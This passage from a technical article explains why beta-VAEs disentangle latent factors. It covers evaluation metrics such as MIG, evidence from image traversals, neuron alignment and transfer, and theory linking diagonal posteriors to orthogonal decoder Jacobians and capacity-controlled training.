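Traversing either latent moves the shape along a slanted line. But z_1 always changes less than z_2 when u is fixed, and always changes more when v is fixed. The linear classifier can therefore identify the fixed factor from which entry is larger, and the FactorVAE metric can identify it from which latent varies least, so both give this code a perfect score. The code fails both tests only at a tilt of 45 degrees, the diagonal code of the opening section, where the two latents change equally.

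The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues is sensitive to smaller tilts. For K factors v_1 to v_K it is

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_a; v_k) − I(z_b; v_k)] / H(v_k)

Here I is mutual information, and z_a and z_b are the latents that carry the most and second-most information about the factor v_k. H(v_k) is the entropy of the factor, which is the logarithm of its number of values if all are equally common. Dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the information in z_b because a factor that one latent already represents reliably should not appear in another.

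Suppose each latent in the example has a total variance of 1 over the dataset, of which noise with σ = 0.2 accounts for 0.04. Each position has 32 values, so its entropy is log 32, or 3.47 nats. Without the tilt, each latent carries about 1.61 nats about its own position and nothing about the other, so the MIG is 1.61 / 3.47, or 0.46. With the tilt, the more informative latent for each position carries about 0.64 nats and the other about 0.14, so the MIG falls to (0.64 − 0.14) / 3.47, or 0.14.

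The untilted code separates the positions perfectly but scores only 0.46, because noise limits how much information a latent can carry about a factor with 32 values. The best beta-VAE that Chen and colleagues trained on dSprites reached 0.50, and the best beta-TCVAE 0.53. In their plots, codes with scores near 0.5 already look disentangled. To score much higher, the latents would need to be almost noise-free, which the KL penalty discourages. Rotation lowers the score further because an ellipse looks the same after half a turn and a square after a quarter turn, so no encoder can distinguish those angles.

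A model can do well on one metric and poorly on another. Among 200 beta-VAEs, Chen and colleagues found one that had disentangled only scale, yet it beat 75 per cent of the others on the original metric. On MIG it beat only 26 per cent. MIG remains in use, but the score depends on whether it is calculated from the posterior means or from sampled codes. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports both, and the score for sampled codes is lower because of the noise in them.

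All three scores require the true factors. MIG needs their values for every image, and the other two need batches of images in which one chosen factor stays fixed. A beta-VAE trains without labels, but using one of these scores to choose beta lets labels influence the final model. Higgins and colleagues say that visual inspection led them to nearly the same beta on dSprites, but a person who inspects traversals also brings ideas about what the factors should be. Kim and Mnih call for a reliable score that doesn't need labels, since unsupervised disentangling is most useful where nobody knows the factors.

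### Faces and chairs

The 2017 paper's evidence on more realistic images consists of traversals. Higgins and colleagues trained a beta-VAE with β = 250 on CelebA photographs and found separate latents for head direction, expression and hairstyle. In an ordinary VAE, the latent that turned the head also changed the expression and the person's apparent gender. On images of chairs, a beta-VAE with β = 5 separated viewing angle, width and leg style. It could also draw an armchair on the round base of an office chair, a combination absent from the dataset. DC-IGN learned only the viewing angle, for which it had labels, and each InfoGAN model learned either the angle or the width.

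Other traversals favour the beta-VAE less clearly. InfoGAN sometimes learned a factor in CelebA, such as the presence of sunglasses, that the beta-VAE did not isolate precisely. One beta-VAE latent changed age and gender together, running from an elderly man to a younger woman. On computer-generated 3D faces, all the models, including the ordinary VAE, separated lighting from head tilt, and setting β = 20 mainly made the range of head turns smoother and wider.

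Chen and colleagues later reported that the beta-VAE's leg-style latent did not affect all chairs consistently. When they extended the traversals on CelebA to six standard deviations, the beta-VAE had difficulty generating a completely bald head, and its gender latent also changed the width of the face.

These traversals show that some factors were isolated, at least in the images displayed, but not how often that happens. For InfoGAN and DC-IGN, Higgins and colleagues reproduced pictures from the original papers, so the comparison is partly between examples that different groups chose.

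### Single neurons in the macaque brain

A different kind of support comes from neuroscience. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared the latents of beta-VAEs with the activity of 159 neurons in area AM, a face-selective area of the cortex. They used existing data, recorded while two macaques looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained 400 beta-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs, using ten random seeds for each of 40 values of beta from 0.5 to 20.

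From these they selected 51 of the most disentangled models without using factor labels. Their selection score, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, compares each model with the nine others trained at the same beta. It is high when the latents of one model match one-to-one with those of another, apart from their order and sign. The score relies on the assumption that well-disentangled models converge on the same code, so it measures agreement between models and only indirectly how well they isolate factors.

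To compare latents with neurons, they predicted each neuron's firing rate from all of a model's latents, using a form of regression that favours few inputs. The alignment score is high when a single latent contributes most of the prediction for each neuron, and low when many latents contribute equally. The beta-VAEs scored higher than ordinary autoencoders and VAEs, PCA, ICA, two face-recognition networks and a largely handcrafted model of faces. The beta-VAEs scored about as well as random subsets of the neurons themselves (p = 0.43 for the difference). Across all 400 models, the alignment score and the disentanglement ranking had a correlation of 0.96.

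The most informative control replaced the real neurons with random weighted averages of them. These averages contain similar information along different axes, and the beta-VAEs aligned with them much less closely. The latents therefore matched the particular axes that single neurons use, which a test of the information in the whole code could not have shown. One caveat is that the team picked the beta-VAEs for their disentanglement and the ordinary VAEs for their performance on the training objective, although the correlation across all 400 models doesn't depend on that choice.

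A latent that matches a neuron may still not match a factor that people can name. The researchers asked 300 people to label the effect of each of 11 latents from a list of 17 options. On average, 32.1 per cent chose the most popular label, compared with 11.8 per cent expected by chance. The figure ranged from 10.9 per cent for the least clear latent to 70.5 per cent for the clearest, so people could agree on a meaning for only some of the latents. They often split their votes between related labels, such as hair length and gender.

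The researchers also acknowledge that the beta-VAEs found only some of the dimensions needed to describe a face. Most of the rival models explained more of the neurons' activity as a group. But the beta-VAE could reconstruct faces it had not seen from 12 neurons, while the ordinary VAE needed 27 for reconstructions that people judged to be about as good. The study is therefore fairly strong evidence that a beta-VAE's axes are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that each axis isolates a single human-named factor.

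Soulos and Isik (2024) later extended the approach to people in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*. They trained a model that enforces statistical independence between its latents. Human raters could interpret most of the latents, and the latents predicted functional MRI responses well. Functional MRI pools the activity of many neurons, so these results do not test whether single latents match single cells.

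### Transfer to new surroundings

If a code represents an object separately from its background, a system that has learned to recognise the object in one place should still recognise it in another. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, tested this in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They trained a beta-VAE on images of the environment, froze its encoder, and trained the agent to act on the codes. They then tested the agent in changed surroundings without further training.

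One task took place in a 3D game with a pink room and a green room, where the agent had to collect cans and balloons and avoid hats and cakes. While it learned to act, it met hats and cans only in the green room. The researchers then tested it with those objects in the pink room. In another task, the agent learned in simulation to reach for an object with a robot arm. The researchers tested it with new camera angles and object colours, and on a real arm.

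In the new surroundings, they report a median improvement of 270.3 per cent over standard agents, which they also describe as a factor of 2.7. In a more informative comparison, the agent with the disentangled encoder transferred significantly better than one whose encoder was an entangled beta-VAE, trained on the same images with a lower beta. When they varied beta to produce encoders that were more or less disentangled, transfer in the game correlated with the disentanglement score at r = 0.6.

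These results mainly show that the code was useful. Traversals did show separate latents for the room and the objects, which is some direct evidence of isolation. But a higher beta also removes information. For the robot arm, the disentangled encoder used only 8 of its 32 latents, while the entangled one used all 32, and an agent may transfer better simply because it has fewer irrelevant details to rely on. The researchers had also arranged the encoder's training images so that every object appeared in every room, which made object and room independent in the data.

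In the game, the standard beta-VAE no longer reconstructed the objects that the agent had to collect at the values of beta needed for disentangling. The researchers therefore had to modify it, and the version that succeeded had a reconstruction term that compared high-level features from another trained network instead of pixels.

### Radio galaxies

Scientists still use beta-VAEs for data with few labels. In *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy*, Joseph Alphonse and Scaife (2026) trained one with β = 2.3 on images of radio sources from Radio Galaxy Zoo. They chose this value to balance good reconstruction against the separation of factors such as the number of components in a source and the asymmetry of its lobes, the clouds of radio emission on either side of a galaxy.

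Astronomers traditionally sort these galaxies into two Fanaroff–Riley classes. In class I, the jets are brightest near the centre and fade outwards, and in class II, the outer edges are brightest. The classes appeared as a continuous transition across the beta-VAE's latent space, and no single latent stored the distinction between them.

Joseph Alphonse and Scaife used the beta-VAE's reconstructions as additional versions of each image when training a larger network to give different versions of an image similar representations. Combined with standard alterations such as rotating and cropping, the reconstructions improved galaxy classification, even though the beta-VAE had no separate latent for galaxy class.

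## Why single latents line up with single factors

With two latents, the density of a standard Gaussian prior depends only on a code's distance from the origin, so rotating a cloud of codes about the origin doesn't change how well it fits the prior. But rotating a disentangled code by 45 degrees makes each latent mix two factors. Something other than the prior must therefore make each latent line up with a single factor.

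The whole ELBO has the same symmetry, as Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, proved. Suppose first that the encoder can output any Gaussian, with a full covariance matrix Σ that lets the noise in one latent correlate with the noise in another. For k latents, the KL term is then

KL = ½ (‖μ‖² + tr Σ − log det Σ − k)

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean vector, tr Σ is the sum of the variances, and det Σ is the determinant, which grows with the volume that the noise fills. A rotation changes none of the three, so it leaves the KL penalty unchanged. If the decoder rotates each code back before using it, the images and the reconstruction term also stay the same. The rotated code therefore has the same loss as the original at every value of beta.

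A preference for independent latents doesn't favour one rotation of the code over another. Rotation changes neither the information in the code nor the sum of total correlation and mismatch with the prior. If it raises one of those two terms, it lowers the other by the same amount, and a beta-VAE weights them equally. Simon and colleagues support the point with normalising flows, which are invertible networks that learn to turn data into Gaussian noise and back. A flow's training objective contains the same total correlation and mismatch terms as the ELBO, yet flows don't generally produce disentangled codes.

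### Where the noise does least damage

In practice, the encoder can output only Gaussians with a diagonal covariance matrix. Rolínek and colleagues assume that this restriction was chosen for computational convenience, hence the "by accident" in their title. Suppose the best noise for some image has σ = 0.1 in one latent and σ = 0.5 in the other. Drawn around the code, this noise forms a long, narrow ellipse along one axis. Rotating the code by 45 degrees tilts the ellipse and gives the noise in the two latents a correlation of −0.92. A diagonal encoder cannot produce a tilted ellipse, and its best substitute, a circle with σ = 0.14, lowers the ELBO by 0.96 nats. If both latents had needed the same noise, the ellipse would have been a circle, and the rotation would not have lowered the ELBO.

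The axes therefore matter when latents need different amounts of noise. To work out how training sets those amounts, Rolínek and colleagues start from a pattern familiar to anyone who trains VAEs. Early in training, the latents divide into passive ones, which add almost nothing to the KL term, and active ones, whose variance σ² is far below 1. Each active latent contributes about

½μ² − log σ − ½

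On dSprites, this approximation stayed within 3 per cent of the exact KL term for the last 91 per cent of training in a beta-VAE with ten latents, and for the last 98 per cent in one with five.

Only −log σ, the latent's precision in nats, depends on the noise. If the means and the total KL are fixed, the precisions of the active latents add up to a constant, C. For two latents, x and y, −log σ_x − log σ_y = C, or σ_x σ_y = e^−C. Making one latent more precise therefore makes the other noisier, so the best allocation puts most of the noise where the decoder responds least.

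Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns two latents into three numbers, which one can think of as three pixels:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Its Jacobian, the table of how fast each pixel changes with each latent, has the columns (4, −3, 5) for x and (1, 1, −1) for y. The noise in x and the noise in y are independent, so the error they cause in the first pixel has variance 16σ_x² + σ_y². Adding up the three pixels gives an average squared error of

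50σ_x² + 3σ_y²

The coefficients 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the two columns. Since the product σ_x σ_y is fixed, the sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens when σ_y is about 4.1 times σ_x. The minimum error is 2√(50 × 3) e^−C, or about 24.5 e^−C.

Suppose we rotate the code by 45 degrees and let the decoder undo the rotation. Without noise, the decoder would produce exactly the same pixels. But the columns now have squared lengths of 30.5 and 22.5, so the minimum error is 2√(30.5 × 22.5) e^−C, or about 52.4 e^−C, more than double the error with the original axes. The encoder would need another 0.76 nats to bring the error back down. The original axes require less precision overall because the two latents differ so much in their effect on the pixels. The encoder can use less precision on y, where errors matter little, and more on x.

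Even the first decoder is not quite the best, because its columns have a dot product of −4 and so are not exactly perpendicular. A small further rotation reduces the minimum error to about 23.2 e^−C. No rotation can reduce it further, because the error depends on the product of the column lengths, and rotation does not change the area of the parallelogram that the columns span. Two vectors that span a given area have the smallest product of lengths when they are perpendicular. The same holds for volumes in higher dimensions, so the arrangement of the noise that minimizes the error always gives the Jacobian orthogonal columns.

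For a nonlinear decoder, Rolínek and colleagues apply this argument to the Jacobian at each image's mean code. They prove that every local minimum of their problem is a global minimum, and that all the Jacobians have orthogonal columns at each minimum. Their problem differs slightly from VAE training because they choose the noise and the rotation freely at each image while holding the rest of the loss fixed, whereas a real network must produce all these choices with one set of weights. They call their own argument "mildly indirect".

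In dSprites, moving a square slightly to the right turns pixels white along its right edge and black along its left edge. Enlarging the square turns pixels white along both edges. The two changes match at the right edge and are opposite at the left, so their dot product is zero and the two columns are orthogonal. The factors also differ in strength. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, point out that moving a sprite typically changes more pixels than resizing it. Two latents that each mixed position with size would not have orthogonal columns, and the noise would do more damage.

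### The link with principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) also produces orthogonal directions. It takes the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Orthogonality alone does not make a VAE equivalent to PCA, because a linear decoder's columns can be orthogonal without following these directions of greatest variance. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, established the equivalence for linear models.

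Suppose a two-dimensional cloud of data has variance 4 along its long axis and 1 along its short axis. The KL term pushes each latent towards a variance of about 1 across the dataset, so the length of each decoder column equals the standard deviation of the data along that column. Along the principal axes, the lengths are 2 and 1, and the minimum noise error is 2 × 2 × 1 × e^−C, or 4 e^−C. Along axes tilted by 45 degrees, both variances are 2.5, and the minimum rises to 5 e^−C. Zietlow and colleagues prove that the principal axes are the best choice for linear VAEs in general, provided the variances along them are distinct.

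The diagonal posterior breaks the symmetry at any beta, so the proof of orthogonality doesn't depend on beta. But beta does determine how much the noise matters. When beta is very small, the encoder can make every latent almost noise-free, so the pressure towards orthogonality is negligible. When beta was very large, Rolínek and colleagues found fewer active latents than factors.

### Removing the restriction on the noise

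If the diagonal posterior causes the alignment, allowing a full covariance matrix should destroy it. Rolínek and colleagues tested this on dSprites with five latents. Their disentanglement score resembles the MIG but uses prediction instead of mutual information. They also measured how far the columns of the decoder's Jacobians were from orthogonal, on a scale where 0 means perfectly orthogonal.

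| Model on dSprites | Disentanglement score | Distance from orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE, β = 4 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| Beta-VAE with full covariance | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

With a full covariance matrix, the beta-VAE did little better than an autoencoder with no noise, and its decoder was almost as far from orthogonal as a random one. The standard beta-VAE's score was modest and varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.15). But runs whose decoders were closer to orthogonal tended to have higher scores, as the explanation predicts.

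Simon and colleagues repeated the test in 2026, this time replacing the diagonal Gaussian posterior with a normalising flow, which can give the noise almost any shape. They left the architecture and training procedure unchanged. Over ten seeds, the average MIG fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on 3D Shapes. A more flexible posterior can match the prior more closely, so if independence caused the alignment, the scores should have risen. The FactorVAE metric fell much less on dSprites, from 0.65 to 0.60, which is unsurprising because it can overlook a moderate tilt.

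In *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, Carl Allen compared posteriors with diagonal and full covariance over a range of betas. On dSprites, both the MIG and the orthogonality of the decoder broadly increased with beta when the covariance was diagonal, but neither showed a clear trend when it was full. On CelebA photographs, the latents of the diagonal models divided sharply into those that changed the image and those that did not, and a lower beta made more of them active. In the full-covariance models, influence on the image declined gradually from one latent to the next. Image quality was similar in both, so the diagonal posterior seems to change mainly the orientation of the code rather than how much it can represent.

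### Changing the pixels but keeping the factors

On this account, the latents follow the pixel changes that the factors cause, so changing the pixels could break the alignment even if the images still contained every factor. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by altering the images. They trained several beta-VAEs from different random seeds and used the MIG to pick one with a disentangled code and one with an entangled code. Both codes were good enough to reconstruct the images, but they distributed the noise along different axes.

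The researchers then froze the two encoders and trained another network to add a faint pattern to every image, making the image easier to decode from the entangled code and harder to decode from the disentangled one. The pattern depended on a single number that the network computed from all the factor values. It could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on dSprites and 0.175 on 3D Shapes, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The altered datasets therefore had the same factors, in the same combinations, as the originals.

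As a control, they replaced the pattern with random noise of the same maximum size. They also tested five other methods, four of which appear below with their average MIG over ten seeds. SlowVAE is a VAE for image sequences whose prior assumes that most factors stay constant from one frame to the next. Permutation Contrastive Learning (PCL) also uses frame order, but it trains a classifier and has no noisy encoder.

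| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Random noise | 3D Shapes: original | Altered | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

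The results on 3D Shapes are strong evidence for the explanation. Every VAE lost more than half its score on the altered images, while random noise of the same size did not lower the scores. PCL's score held steady, so the factors could still be recovered from the altered images. PCL has extra information from the order of the frames, but so does SlowVAE, whose score fell from 0.53 to 0.13.

The dSprites results are less clear. Random noise alone reduced the beta-VAE's MIG from 0.23 to 0.14, more than half of the total fall, and it hurt FactorVAE more than the pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that dSprites images differ so little that the noise hides weak factors such as orientation.

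Retuning the models on the altered 3D Shapes did not solve the problem. A much stronger penalty restored some of the separation, but only once the models had fewer active latents than there were factors, so they could no longer represent every factor.

Related work places more emphasis on the reconstruction term. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, argue that noise in the code makes the decoder confuse images whose codes are close together. The reconstruction error is smaller when the confused images have similar pixels, so training places similar images next to each other. In the standard datasets, a small change in a factor usually changes the pixels only slightly, so the code preserves the order of the factor's values.

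If a chess piece always stands in the middle of a square, images of it on adjacent squares share no more of its pixels than images of it in opposite corners, so the reconstruction term does not push the codes for adjacent squares close together. Michlo and colleagues built a dataset with this property, and VAE-based methods failed to disentangle it. When they changed the reconstruction loss so that it depended on how far apart two positions were, the methods succeeded. Reduced overlap between neighbouring shapes may also explain why Higgins and colleagues got lower scores after they thinned out dSprites.

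Distances between images cannot explain the choice of axes, however, because rotating the code doesn't change the distances within it. Michlo and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that VAEs disentangle by accident. But their account and that of Rolínek and colleagues complement each other. Pixel distances can explain why a factor's values appear in the right order, and the diagonal noise can explain why they lie along a single axis.

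### The case of equal variance

Horizontal and vertical position are harder to explain with the PCA account. In dSprites, averaged over all the shapes and angles, a small step sideways changes the images about as much as a small step upwards, so linear PCA does not favor these two directions over any other perpendicular pair.

Rolínek and colleagues tested a linear beta-VAE on two factors spread uniformly over a square, which they embedded in three dimensions. When both factors had the same scale, the code was rotated by a different angle on each restart, and the disentanglement score averaged only 0.51. Stretching one factor by 20 per cent raised the score to 0.76, and stretching it by 50 per cent raised it to 0.98.

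Yet nonlinear beta-VAEs usually do find horizontal and vertical position, as in the dSprites models of Higgins and colleagues and of Kim and Mnih. This is probably because the positions are spread evenly across the frame, while the prior is bell-shaped. To match the prior, a nonlinear encoder has to spread out the positions near the edges of the frame, so the same step in the latent moves the shape less there than at the centre.

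Consider a square that is centred horizontally but is 93 per cent of the way up its vertical range. In a code that matches the prior, its horizontal latent is 0 and its vertical latent is 1.5. A small step in the horizontal latent moves the square about three times as far as the same step in the vertical latent, so the two columns of the Jacobian have unequal lengths and the latents need different amounts of noise. If a rotation of 45 degrees mixes the latents, the columns are no longer orthogonal, and the encoder needs another 0.53 nats of precision to keep the error the same.

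The extra penalty is zero at the centre of the frame and wherever else the two latents are equally far from 0. Over all positions, it averages about 0.31 nats per image when the noise is small, and a beta of 4 raises that to about 1.25 nats. This gives the horizontal and vertical axes a small but consistent advantage. A linear model cannot produce this advantage because its decoder responds equally strongly at every position. If the positions formed a round Gaussian cloud instead, the encoder would not need to stretch anything and the tie would remain.

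Simon and colleagues derive the same condition with a more general argument. They prove that if the factors are independent and affect the image in orthogonal directions, the data determine the factors up to order and rescaling, as long as at most one factor is Gaussian. Uniform positions satisfy this condition.

An experiment with more realistic images supports this explanation only in part. In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary VAE on coloured sprites that varied in position, size and colour. In their best model, the latents for horizontal and vertical position had correlations of 0.996 and 0.989 with the true values. But they replaced the Gaussian prior with a Beta distribution for each latent, to match how they had generated the factors. That prior is not symmetric under rotation, so the prior itself could have helped fix the axes. They also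 left out shape and rotation, which they expected to cause problems.

### What later theory adds and disputes

Reizinger and colleagues also restated the explanation as a property of the ELBO. They consider a decoder whose own noise is close to zero, and an encoder flexible enough to find the best diagonal posterior for every image. In that limit, they argue, the ELBO approaches

log p(x) − [Σ_j log ‖c_j‖ − log |det J|]

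where J is the decoder's Jacobian and c_j is its column for latent j. The bracket is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise. For the three-pixel decoder, with the area that its columns span in place of the determinant, the bracket is 0.06 nats before the 45-degree rotation and 0.82 nats after it. The difference is the 0.76 nats of extra precision found earlier. The gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood, usually considered a defect of VAEs, is therefore what favours some axes over others.

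The result assumes as many latents as pixels and small decoder noise, and image models do not meet these conditions. Raising beta has the same effect as assuming more decoder noise, so the models that disentangle best are further from meeting the second condition. Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether the theory covers the settings people use.

Allen disputes the proof. In an appendix to the April 2026 version of *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, he lists three errors. One is an inequality that bounds the difference between two vectors' squared lengths by the squared length of the vectors' difference. This fails for 3 and 2, since 9 − 4 = 5 but (3 − 2)² = 1. Another is a step that drops a potentially large term for the decoder's curvature. These objections undermine the proof as written, but they do not show that its conclusion is wrong. In numerical tests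 by Reizinger and colleagues, the ELBO approached their formula, not the plain log-likelihood, as the decoder noise shrank. Simon and colleagues still cite the result as proved.

In place of the limit, Allen uses an exact identity. For a decoder f with Gaussian noise of variance s², the best Gaussian posterior for an image has a covariance matrix Σ that satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/(βs²)) E_q[JᵀJ − (x − f(z))ᵀH]

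JᵀJ is the matrix of dot products between the Jacobian's columns, and H contains the decoder's second derivatives. A diagonal posterior can be the best one only if the right-hand side is diagonal. For a linear decoder, H is zero, so the columns must be orthogonal. For a nonlinear decoder, the identity constrains only the average of the two terms over the posterior, so the columns may not be orthogonal at individual codes if the deviations average out or the second-derivative term cancels them. Allen suggests this as a reason VAEs do not disentangle reliably.

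The identity also shows that raising beta widens the posteriors. For a linear decoder, the variance of each latent's noise is 1 / (1 + ‖c_j‖²/(βs²)). For the three-pixel decoder with s² = 1, raising beta from 1 to 4 increases the two standard deviations from 0.14 and 0.50 to 0.27 and 0.76. Wider posteriors extend the constraint over more of the latent space and make neighbouring posteriors overlap, so the same part of the decoder has to fit several images at once. They also blur the reconstructions. Allen therefore tried lowering beta from 1 to 0.001 during training on dSprites. The resulting model produced sharp images and a well-disentangled code, whereas a constant beta of 0.001 gave sharp images but poor disentanglement.

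Allen defines disentanglement as the distribution of images splitting into independent factors, which requires the columns to be orthogonal and the length of each column to depend only on its own latent. The factors of dSprites do not satisfy the second condition exactly, because moving a large heart changes more pixels than moving a small one. Allen's proof that the factors are unique also requires the log-density of the images to curve differently along each factor. For two uniformly distributed positions, that curvature is zero in both directions, so the theorem does not cover this hard case.

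Researchers agree less about how well experiments support the theory. Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024), in *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, write that researchers had tested the orthogonality hypothesis only on linear VAEs and that its theoretical justification was still an open problem. The first claim seems too strong, since Rolínek and colleagues had measured orthogonality in nonlinear decoders on dSprites and on two sets of small greyscale images. Bhowal and colleagues analyse the linear and nonlinear parts of the networks separately. Allen objects that a function can be divided into such parts in more than one way.

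Simon and colleagues go furthest by dropping the requirement that the factors be independent. They assume instead that every combination of factor values can occur, however rarely. They prove that this determines the factors up to order and rescaling, provided that the factors' effects on the image are orthogonal and meet a technical condition on how they vary. They tested the theory by training 720 normalising flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The flows fitted the data well with or without a penalty for non-orthogonal columns, but only those with the penalty came close to recovering the factors. Those flows did about as well whether the factors were dependent or independent.

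The assumption about combinations is necessary because orthogonality alone permits other codes. For example, changing a point's distance from a centre and changing its angle around that centre also move it in perpendicular directions. The entangled models that Zietlow and colleagues trained on 3D Shapes used such a code. In the plane of two latents, the angle encoded wall colour and the distance from the centre encoded the scene's orientation.

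Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, which rests on a theorem about data with no such restrictions. Their proof, though, applies only if the factors of interest affect the pixels in orthogonal directions. Zietlow and colleagues' altered images contain every combination of factors, but the faint pattern in them depends on several factors at once. Changing any of those factors also changes the pattern in a similar way, so their effects on the image are no longer orthogonal.

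## Which factors are encoded first, and which are lost

Unequal noise can align a latent with a factor only if the code contains that factor. The KL penalty limits how much information the code can hold, so a beta-VAE may leave some factors out. Which factors it keeps depends mainly on how much each one improves the reconstruction.

### Latents as noisy channels

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) compares each latent to a noisy communication channel. The encoder sends a mean μ, noise with standard deviation σ is added, and the decoder receives the sum. A passive latent transmits nothing. A channel can carry more information only if the encoder spreads the means further apart or reduces the noise, and both raise the KL term. The KL term, averaged over the data, is an upper bound on the information the latents transmit. The bound can be loose because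 the KL also counts dependence between latents and mismatch with the prior.

When capacity is scarce, training places similar images next to each other, for the reason Michlo and colleagues later developed. Burgess and colleagues illustrate this with images of a blurry dot that varies only in horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, and in some places a small step in one latent made the dot jump or produced two dots. A beta-VAE with β = 150 used two latents, and the dot moved smoothly along both.

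When capacity is scarce, the model also has to use it where it improves the reconstruction most. Suppose the image is a white square 12 pixels wide. If the decoder draws the square in the wrong place, with no overlap, 144 pixels that should be white are black and 144 that should be black are white, so 288 are wrong. If the place is right but the square is only 8 pixels wide, 80 pixels are wrong. If only the angle is wrong, by 45 degrees, about 49 are. A model that can store very little should therefore store position. As capacity grows, it can record position more precisely, until a rough record of size would improve the reconstruction more than further precision in position.

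### Position, then scale, then shape and rotation

Burgess and colleagues tested this prediction on dSprites with a simplified model that received the true factors instead of images. The model multiplied each factor by a learned scale, added noise of a learned size, and passed the results to a decoder that drew the image. Because each factor had its own channel from the start, the experiment shows which factors improve reconstruction enough to justify the capacity they use, but not whether an encoder would separate them.

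To control the capacity, they replaced the usual penalty with one on any departure from a target C:

E_q[log p(x|z)] − γ |KL(q(z|f) ‖ p(z)) − C|

A large γ keeps the KL close to a target C, which rose steadily from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. Below about 5 nats, the model used only the two position channels and divided the capacity equally between them. The scale channel began to carry information at about 6 nats, and shape and rotation followed later.

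| Total KL | What the reconstructions show |
|---|---|
| 3.1 nats | Position only |
| 7.3 nats | Position and scale |
| 15.4 nats | Position, scale and shape |
| 23.8 nats | All of these and rotation |

At 3.1 nats, each coordinate has about 1.55 nats, enough to distinguish fewer than five of its 32 values, so the model draws a blurred patch in roughly the right place. At 23.8 nats, the images are nearly perfect. Identifying any image in dSprites takes only 13.5 nats, so at least 10 of the 23.8 cannot be information about the image. Because the factors are independent, the excess must be mismatch between the codes and the prior.

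### Raising the capacity during training

Burgess and colleagues turned this result into a training schedule for a real beta-VAE. They used the same penalty with γ = 1000 and raised C from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps on dSprites, or to 50 nats on CelebA. The model should first learn position in one or two latents, then add further factors in unused latents without disturbing those already learned. The user sets the number of nats directly instead of setting the weight on the KL term.

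On a coloured version of dSprites, the trained model had separate latents for x position, y position, scale, shape and rotation, and three more for colour. The other two of its ten latents were passive. The reconstructions were sharp, unlike those of a beta-VAE with a fixed high beta. The evidence consists of traversals, without scores or comparisons across random seeds. On images of chairs, most traversals changed one or a few recognisable features, and Burgess and colleagues say it is unclear what the right axes would be.

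Capacity targets are still in use. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) includes one in its objective and counts a latent as informative if its average KL exceeds a set threshold.

Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *ControlVAE*, reach the target by adjusting beta itself. At each training step they measure the error e, the target KL minus the actual KL, and set

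β = K_p / (1 + exp(e)) − K_i Σ e + β_min

The sum runs over all steps so far. This is a standard feedback controller, like those that hold a machine at a fixed speed. With K_p = 0.01, the first term is tiny, so changes in beta come mostly from the sum. With K_i = 0.001, a KL that stays 2 nats above its target for 1,000 steps raises beta by about 2. A KL below the target lowers beta.

Shao and colleagues raised the KL target in steps from 0.5 to 18 nats on dSprites. Beta started high and fell to about 1.8 by the end of training, which reduced the reconstruction error. Over five seeds, the MIG averaged 0.54 with a final target of 18 nats and 0.56 with 16. A model using the penalty of Burgess and colleagues, with a fixed weight of 100, scored 0.51. FactorVAE also scored 0.56, so the controller's advantage is mainly sharper images.

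Shao and colleagues scored each factor separately, using a variant of the MIG. Across five models, the two position factors scored between 0.70 and 0.75 and scale between 0.54 and 0.70, but neither shape nor rotation exceeded 0.15. Shape and rotation, the last factors to enter the code, are also the ones that the latents isolate worst. It is less certain which of the two enters first. Rotation entered before shape in the run that Shao and colleagues plot, but Burgess and colleagues found the reverse.

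### An exact threshold in a simplified model

In a linear Gaussian model, we can calculate exactly which parts of the data survive. In this simplified model, the encoder and decoder only scale and add their inputs, and the data consist of independent Gaussian components in perpendicular directions. Each component has a variance v and its own latent. The decoder adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance s (the s² of the previous section).

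If a latent carries R nats about its component, the smallest possible average squared error is v e^(−2R). Each extra nat therefore divides the remaining error by about 7.4. In the reconstruction term, a squared error counts as the error divided by 2s. At the optimum the codes match the prior, so the KL equals R and the component contributes

−v e^(−2R) / (2s) − βR

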